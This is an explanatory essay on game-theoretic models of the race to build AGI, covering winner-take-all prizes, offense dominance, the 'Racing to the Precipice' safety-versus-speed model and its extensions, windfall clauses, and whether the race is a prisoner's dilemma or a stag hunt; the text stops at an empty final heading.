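# Models of the race to AGI: winner-take-all prizes, offense dominance and gradual progress

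## What a race to AGI is, and six questions to ask of any model of it

The race to AGI is the competition among companies, and among the states behind them, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all such work. Most writing on the subject treats the United States and China as the main contestants, with a handful of companies building the systems. Nobody can rerun the competition to see how else it could have gone, so people reason about it with simplified models, such as two-player games, equations in which rivals trade safety for speed, and comparisons with the nuclear arms race. Their conclusions range from "race harder" to "there is no race", and much of the difference comes from a few starting assumptions.

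Neither "AGI" nor "race" has one agreed meaning. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists several definitions of the first term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "emerging" to "superhuman". Other definitions use an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent. A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not another, which is a problem for any model that needs a finishing line. Helen Toner (2026), a writer on AI policy, would rather people drop the term and name the milestone they think will change everything, such as fully automated AI research.

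Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds of race: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many rounds and many winners, and a platform race, decided by whose systems other people adopt. According to Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the AGI race is intense because of the expectation that the first state to succeed will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Such an expectation can drive a race even if it is false.

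### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, which here means a company or a government. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about.

Two bakeries on one street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, each makes 100 a week. If both open, they split about the same trade, pay extra wages, and make 80 each. If only one opens, it takes some of its neighbour's customers and makes 120, while the neighbour makes 60. Opening is a dominant strategy because it earns more whatever the other bakery does (120 rather than 100 if the other stays shut, 80 rather than 60 if it opens). So both open, and each makes 20 a week less than if both had stayed shut. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its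 own choice.

A game can have an equilibrium without a dominant strategy. Suppose instead that Sunday shoppers visit the street only when both shops are open. Each bakery now makes 110 if both open, while a bakery that opens alone makes 90 and its neighbour still makes 100. Each bakery's best choice depends on what its neighbour does, and the game has two equilibria, one with both shops open and one with both shut. Only the payoffs have changed, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over which payoffs are correct.

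### Three features and how to measure them

A contest is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. The natural measure is the share left to the runner-up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on superintelligence, gives a payoff of 1 to a player who wins safely and 1 − W to one who loses safely, where W lies between 0 and 1. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing; at W = 0 coming second costs nothing. The paper handles the chance of winning separately. When both players hold back, the frontrunner wins with probability

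P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ the uncertainty about the technology. A lead equal to σ wins about 73 percent of the time, and a lead five times as large wins more than 99 percent of the time. How much hangs on winning and how much winning hangs on the lead are thus different quantities, though loose talk of "winner-take-all" tends to merge them.

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at a given level of technology and spending. One measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defense of a given cost. Defense has the advantage if overcoming a billion dollars of defenses costs three billion, and the technology is offense-dominant if it costs only a hundred million. This measure applies to weapons that both sides could have. A leader whose weapons are a generation newer may beat a laggard even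 where defense is easier, so offense dominance and a rival's technological lead are separate reasons to fear coming second.

Progress is gradual if capability grows in many steps, each useful in itself, with no single finishing line. We can measure how gradual it is by the share of the total value that a developer earns before the end. Unlike half an atomic bomb, which is worth nothing, AI that falls short of AGI already has customers. Graylin reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. The measure's weakness is that the total includes a final prize that nobody has seen. If that last step were worth a thousand times as much as today's revenues, even large revenues today would be a small share of the total.

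These features are easy to confuse. A prize can be winner-take-all in a market but not in war. Even if one company's assistant won every customer on earth, a rival state with nuclear submarines would be no easier to invade. Conversely, a dozen firms might sell near-identical chatbots at thin margins while one government turned the same technology into weapons its rivals could not resist. Graylin argues against a winner-take-all race partly from usage data for Cursor, a coding tool, in which the top model changed nearly every month during 2025. This is good evidence about the market, but rather weak evidence about war.

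Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a close contest either. Suppose two developers each double their capability every year, without jumps, and one is six months behind the other. The leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if greater capability also speeds up research, the leader's next doubling takes less time than the follower's, and the ratio keeps growing even though no single step matters much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N at which an AI dominates everything at level N − 1, when dominance may instead depend on being several levels ahead. A lead that large is hard to build if competitors can steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and continue from there.

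### "Months behind" against "no threshold"

The argument took its current form in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with equipment some twenty to thirty years ahead destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. If AI systems improve their successors very quickly, in what he and others call an intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough.

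He infers from this that arms control would be extremely unstable. Once both governments take AGI seriously, each will see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" and fear that the other is secretly breaking the treaty. He proposes that the United States and its allies keep a "healthy lead", closer to two years than two months, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear who will win.

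The argument depends on how fast military technology advances. If a century of progress takes a decade, a one-year lead is worth ten years of progress at the ordinary pace, so a lead of two or three years reproduces the gap of the Gulf War. A three-month lead is worth only two and a half years, and armies routinely fight with equipment older than that. For three months to be worth twenty years, military technology would have to advance at eighty times its ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner does suggest a shortcut, in which superhuman hacking shuts down a rival's forces before the leader has built any new weapons in quantity. Still, the claim that a lead of months could be decisive is conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, which deserves as much scrutiny as the claim itself.

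Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, takes the opposing view in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief. He writes that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". In his view, the economic gains go to the country that first spreads AI through its industries, and the military gains may go to the country that fields tested systems fastest, even if another country has the newest model.

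*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes the case more fully. The atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. In their view, a lead of a few months is not critical. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in private firms, know how to build AI systems, so secrets get out and rivals catch up. Businesses also take decades to reorganise around a new capability.

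Some of these objections don't apply to Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires a growing gap but no threshold. Slow adoption across the economy is evidence against his forecast of an industrial boom, but a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for accountants and hospitals to adopt AI. A better objection is that followers could imitate the leader quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, but points out that if the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about AI systems improving their successors, and that the result might include some sudden effects. The disagreement over how much a lead of months matters therefore depends largely on whether AI can accelerate AI research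 faster than followers can copy the results.

### Decisive advantage and shared disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared outcome a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without choosing to use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most discussed way of using it, which is to stop every other AI program by threat or military force.

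Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a criterion that is easier to test than world domination. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt, on its own, everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Requiring political will changes some verdicts. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but would be useless to a democracy. In the late 1940s only the United States had atomic bombs, and some senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. Whether the United States had the ability is also debatable. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the American monopoly as an example of decisive advantage. Another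 replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany, and that bombing a few cities might simply have prompted its army to advance across the rest of Europe.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a company with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity ten-thousandfold and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. A large state starts with a much bigger share of the world's resources, so an advance that leaves a laboratory far short of dominance might be enough to make a state dominant.

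Besides who wins, a race also matters for its shared disaster risk, the chance that one developer's unsafe system harms everyone. *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group, likens the race to a tragedy of the commons with a winner-takes-all prize, in which each competitor gains by neglecting safety but does a little harm to everyone.

A simple example shows how the prize and the risk interact. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, winning is worth 1, and a disaster leaves both with 0. A developer that skips tests while its rival does them raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, but a winner that has skipped tests causes a disaster one time in ten. Suppose first that the runner-up gets nothing. If the rival tests, skipping has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.50 for testing. If the rival skips, the values are 0.45 and 0.40. Skipping is therefore the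 dominant strategy, and each developer ends up with an expected 0.45 when both could have had 0.50 by testing. Now suppose the runner-up gets 0.6 instead of nothing, provided there is no disaster. If the rival tests, testing is worth 0.80 and skipping 0.78. If the rival skips, the values are 0.724 and 0.720. Testing is now the dominant strategy by a small margin, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

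### Six questions

Models of the race differ mainly in their answers to these questions. Some leave out one or two of the questions, which implies an answer without any argument for it.

1. What does the winner get? The answer should give the runner-up's share, and give it separately for markets and for war. It should also explain how a capability becomes a prize. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, denies that building AGI would convert automatically into dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to tasks where it works and is worth the cost.

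2. Can the leader use its lead to stop a rival? Aschenbrenner thinks that a sufficient lead could disarm even a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks that nuclear-armed states will remain able to destroy one another whatever AGI does.

3. Do intermediate steps pay? If they do, a developer that pauses gives up income now, but one that comes second has something to show for its trouble. If they do not, everything rides on the finish.

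4. Who bears an accident? A developer that alone suffers from its own carelessness has reason to take care. Once the harm falls on everyone, part of the cost drops out of its calculation, and being careful oneself gives no protection against a careless rival.

5. What do the players know about each other? More knowledge is not obviously safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that information about rivals can increase the danger, whereas Sarah Kreps locates the main danger in a long period when states must guess at each other's capabilities. Beliefs matter here as much as facts, since a government that wrongly expects to be disarmed may still strike first.

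6. Can they make an agreement and check it? Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps and Fearon, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. Its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need a view into each state's military and economic secrets before they could tell whether anyone was cheating.

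## Racing to the Precipice: one prize, and safety traded for speed

A developer that takes fewer precautions may finish sooner, and its rivals know this too. Armstrong and colleagues built a small model of how much safety each developer will give up under this pressure. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, issued it as a technical report in October 2013, and it appeared in the journal AI & Society in 2016. Much of the later formal work on the AI race extends or disputes the model.

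In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner deploys its AI, so the losers' precautions don't reduce this risk.

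Safety ranges from 0 to 1, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. At µ = 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while capability is worth up to ten. At µ = 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them, whatever their capabilities.

If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

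Enmity, e, is the ratio of what a team loses by coming second to what it loses in a disaster. Suppose a government values winning at 100, coming second at 0 and a disaster at −900. It loses 100 by coming second and 1,000 in a disaster, so e is 0.1, even if it detests its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives disaster a separate penalty, which can exceed the whole gain from winning, so losing control of an AI can be worse than losing the race. The 2013 model represents this with a low e.

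### When nobody knows who is ahead

The simplest version assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory knows its budget and staff, but it may not know how hard AGI is or which approach leads there. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state.

Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε.

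The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = se, so the team gains εse/µ.

The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

At the Nash equilibrium these two amounts are equal, since otherwise the team would want to change its safety level. Setting se/µ = 1/n gives

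s = µ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). It rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and it falls as capability becomes more important.

### Private and public information

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Strong teams can then afford more safety than weak ones. Writing K for en − e + 1, the equilibrium is s = x/K, again with a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the probability of disaster is

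1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is less than K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader wins, but it must choose a safety level low enough that the second team doesn't want to overtake it. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff would be the same amount. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. For example, with e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. The second team then expects about 0.2 whether it cuts its safety enough to win or stays behind.

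The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), so for µ below e the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

For larger µ we add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because some leaders now have a bigger lead than they can spend on safety.

The probabilities of disaster for two teams are:

| Enmity e | Capability range µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
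| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In the first row, teams that know nothing all choose a safety level of 0.5. When each team learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number, so a team at 0.2 chooses 0.1 and a team at 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weak team gambles because it will probably lose otherwise, but surprisingly, the strong team is also less careful than when it knew nothing. This happens because strong teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, which makes the range of scores half as wide as before. The same cut in safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much.

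In the first row, where e = 1, average safety is the same under private and public information because the race has the same mathematics as an auction. A team's capability corresponds to the value of the prize to a bidder, its capability minus its safety to the bid, and the winning team's safety to the winner's profit. That profit is the same on average in a sealed-bid auction, which corresponds to private information, as in an open one, which corresponds to public information.

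The risks are no longer equal in the second row because safety cannot exceed 1. A leader that knows it is 1.5 points ahead can use only one point of that lead for safety, while a leader that knows it has a close rival still cuts safety sharply. The difference becomes large as µ grows. At µ = 10 and e = 1, two teams run a risk of about 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is very unlikely when µ is large, whereas with public information the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are.

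In the third row the order reverses, and public information is safer than private. A laggard that gets half the prize from a rival's success has less reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is behind can take more care too. Halving e doubles the leader's safety for any small gap, from Δ to 2Δ. With private information, the same change raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. For two teams at µ = 1, the risk under private information never falls below one in three for any e above zero, because a team that took more care would mostly be letting a weaker and more reckless rival win.

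"Racing to the Precipice" says in its abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Its formulas support a narrower claim, that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, and that ignorance would be hard to arrange. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability or for all capabilities to be public depends on e and µ, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and µ are low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher, though they add that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement would need.

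### Why more teams usually make it worse

With e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0.50 to 0.80 with no information, and from 0.67 to 0.83 in the other two cases. A team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose by cutting corners on safety than a team with one chance in two. When capabilities are public, extra teams also make a close competitor to the leader more likely.

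As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when information is private and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. With public information and the same values, it rises from 10 to 22 percent.

Later models lead to the same general conclusion in different ways. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When the pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

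Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons laboratories go too fast. Each laboratory wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan models three laboratories moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and run a risk of about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of that gap in risk. If the shared danger is removed first, the contest explains less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

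These numbers are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value produces that choice. This method attributes to the contest all the speed that the other forces in the model can't explain. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's averaged share falls to 44 percent.

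If close rivals are dangerous, one might try to help the leader get further ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model where developers buy computing power instead of starting with a fixed capability. Making computing power cheap enough for one developer brings the risk of disaster as close to zero as one likes, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk, especially if it helps a laggard catch up. Outside the model, the large subsidy has an obvious drawback, which is that the government would be deliberately creating a developer that no one can challenge.

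### When the best team doesn't always win

In the 2013 model a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. Their paper, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, keeps the same choice of safety and the same payoffs for two states, but a state whose score is d points ahead of its rival's wins with probability

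1 / (1 + exp(−md)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. The curve is the same one that gave the frontrunner's chance of winning in the previous section, with m in place of 1/σ.

Decisiveness, or how reliably the leader wins, is separate from enmity. For example, a lottery for control of the world would have high enmity but no decisiveness.

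Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk generally rises with decisiveness, m. If two states are level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at m = 10, but by only half as much at m = 5. When decisiveness is low, luck decides most of the outcome, so a state gains little by taking extra risks for a small lead. When it is very low, both states choose full safety.

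They also find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the riskier of the two changes at m = 6. When capabilities are public, states that see a wide gap compete less, but states that see a narrow one cut safety sharply. Lower decisiveness quickly weakens the second effect, because the dangerous races under public information are the close ones, where a small cut in safety matters most. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

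Even above m = 6 the difference need not be large. With the same values of µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5 percent for both kinds of information. The original warning against public information therefore applies only to races in which small leads settle the outcome, losing does great harm to a team, and µ is large enough for some leads to be wasted. People have these conditions in mind when they call the race winner-take-all. If any of them fails, telling rivals where they stand may well make them safer.

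Nobody has measured m for AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. On this view, a race becomes more decisive and more dangerous as the goal gets closer. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily and tested the bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits their view, but rivalry can't fully explain the risks, because the project kept taking unnecessary ones after Germany's defeat had become apparent,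 according to a footnote in the same paper.

Two of their other examples concern information. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had let drift. The United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. In the missile race of the same years, Soviet boasts and secrecy led the US Air Force to estimate privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

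The second case, the missile race, is weaker support than it first appears. The United States was ahead but believed it was behind, whereas a state in the model knows its own capability and the range its rival's might fall in. The missile race shows the danger of a bad estimate, which is a different argument for openness. Neither contest closely resembles a race in which one side's failed launch destroys both.

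Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose that the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's and that neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. With µ = 1.44, enmity of 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness, each state's safety level falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent. Each state takes fewer precautions because it now gets only part of their benefit.

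### Sharing the prize

Since enmity drives much of the risk, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause to distribute wealth more fairly. AI firms would promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to the 2013 model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) and found that it could also make the race safer.

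Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d be the firms' dislike of the causes that receive it. At d = 0 a donation is as good to a firm as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Winner and loser benefit equally from the donated part, so they compete only for the rest.

Suppose two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 will know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a clause, the probability of disaster is 23 percent, and each firm's expected payoff before the race is 0.58. If they agree that the winner will give 80 percent of the prize to causes with d = 0.2, their effective enmity falls to about 0.12 and the probability of disaster falls to 6 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.74, because the lower risk of disaster outweighs what the firm would lose by giving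 away most of the prize if it won.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous, because there is more risk to remove. In the example above, if d is at most about 0.4, a firm would do better by pledging the entire prize than by having no clause. With many competitors, a firm may accept the clause even if it likes the recipients less than its rivals.

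They also consider firms that sign after learning who is ahead. If d is again 0.2, a leader that would have won with a safety level of 0.4 can reach full safety by pledging 65 percent of the prize, which raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.87. But a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway, whose signature may matter most, gains nothing by signing and gives up part of its winnings.

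The clause works less well if firms don't know each other's capabilities. In the same example with private information, the risk under the 2013 formula is 19 percent without a clause and at least 8 percent with one that pledges anything less than the whole prize.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the prize can be divided and given away, as money can. A promise of donations would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest. Even between firms, the winner may have become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it by the time the promise falls due.

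### Answers to the six questions

The runner-up gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, and this one number covers both commercial and military competition. The model takes e as given and leaves out how an AI system produces wealth or power. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because the states are bitter rivals or because the technology gives its owner a large advantage. They expect even enemies to cut few corners on safety in a race for a slightly better fighter jet.

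In this model, a leader cannot use its lead to stop a rival, and a loser cannot attack, sabotage or catch up. Offense dominance can enter only through e, because a state that expects the winner to disarm it has more to lose by coming second. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to one half. But a state that fears losing can respond only by cutting its own safety, whereas in reality it might bomb a data centre. Decisiveness here describes the race to build the technology, before anyone uses it, so it does not measure offense dominance, although models of war use the same parameter for the attacker's advantage.

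The model has one prize, one decision and no passage of time, so intermediate steps earn nothing. This is its largest departure from the actual AI industry, and it isn't obvious whether adding intermediate revenue would raise or lower the risk. That revenue would give the runner-up something to keep, which lowers e. But it would also reward firms for releasing each product early, so they might cut corners many times instead of once. Models in which a leader and a laggard choose when to deploy an unsafe system deal with this directly.

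In the model, an accident hurts everyone equally, and only the winner can cause one, except in an extension where the loser's tests are dangerous too. The model also rules out small accidents. A team learns whether its precautions were good enough only when it wins, so teams can't learn from a near miss to be more careful.

These models look most closely at what the players know, but they cover only knowledge of capability, not knowledge of what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call the 2013 model static and study two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster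 can become an equilibrium. Faster detection does not always help, because when firms also doubt that their rivals are rational, it can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

Sharing the technology has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real laboratories publish late and leave things out. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

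The teams in the 2013 model make no safety agreement, though they would gain a great deal from one. With two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, each team wins half the time at equilibrium and half of its wins end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had to choose full safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.50. Cutting safety equally gives neither team an advantage and makes disaster more likely. However, enforcing such an agreement would require inspectors to see how careful each team really was. A windfall clause needs no inspection during the race, because it requires only that someone can make the winner pay.

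Experiments are needed to test whether people choose the safety levels that the formulas predict. Armstrong and colleagues describe the model as simple and list possible refinements, including uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In the 2016 version, they hope the model can be used to reduce the danger if its results persist "in more realistic models and analysis". The finding that enmity raises risk has held up well in the extensions, but the warning about information does not hold in general, so it would be unwise to base a policy of secrecy on it.

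## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: two players who race or pause

The teams in "Racing to the Precipice" all compete, and they choose only how careful to be. In a simpler kind of game, two states or two companies choose between racing and pausing. Researchers use it to find out whether either would pause if it expected its rival to pause too.

People who expect any pause to collapse usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather neither raced than both did. The two bakeries that each lose 20 a week by opening on Sundays are in a prisoner's dilemma. Others call the race a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. A hunter does best to wait for the stag if the other waits too, but catches nothing if the other goes after a rabbit. This game has two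 equilibria, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to enforce a treaty to pause, because each side gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the treaty as long as it believes that the other will.

### The switch point

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows that one small model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Winning the race to superintelligence is worth W to a state if it keeps control of its system. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth L, which is negative. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both states suffer a disaster worth D. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds alone always wins, and if both build, each wins half the time.

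A state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − q)L + qD |
| Race | (1 − q)W + qD | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD |

If the rival races, racing beats pausing by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive unless disaster is certain. Pausing doesn't reduce the risk in this case, because the rival will build the system anyway.

If the rival pauses, racing is better only when (1 − q)W is larger than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the disaster without its minus sign. The two are equal at

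q* = W/(W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q*, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a stag hunt above q*.

Suppose that W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Then q* is 10 percent. At q = 5 percent, a state that races alone expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is more than the 0 it would get if it paused too. At q = 20 percent, it expects 0.80 − 1.80 = −1, so it would rather pause.

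The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". According to the formula, he is right only if the harm from a disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning. One reader of the post thought this possible, since a winner might use the resources of the whole universe for its own ends. The reader also said that anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

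L doesn't appear in the formula for q* because a state that races alone can't lose, and neither can two states that pause. The fear of losing therefore never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can affect the game when the risk is very low. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing were only half as bad, both states would prefer a race to a mutual pause whenever q is below about 2.7 percent, so a treaty to pause would benefit neither.

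### How much trust a pause needs

A stag hunt makes a pause possible, but a state still has to decide whether to trust its rival. The post doesn't calculate how much trust this takes, but it can be worked out from the payoffs. At q = 20 percent, pausing instead of racing raises a state's payoff by 1 if the rival pauses (0 instead of −1) and lowers it by 0.8 if the rival races (−2.6 instead of −1.8). Pausing is therefore the better choice only if the state believes the chance that its rival will pause is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent.

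Now make losing worse, with L = −5. Pausing while the rival races then costs 2.4 instead of 0.8, and the state must be 71 percent sure. With W = 1 and D = −9, the same arithmetic gives:

| Chance of losing control, q | Confidence needed if L = −1 | Confidence needed if L = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Aschenbrenner's fear of being "permanently left behind" therefore makes a pause harder to reach, but it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is just above the switch point q*, the difference between the two games matters little in practice, because few governments are 90 percent sure that a rival will keep its promises. The argument for a pause is much stronger when the risk is well above q*.

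A similar switch occurs in the repeated game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Unsafe play has a higher payoff in every round, but accumulated risk can leave both players worse off.

### Slowing down without stopping

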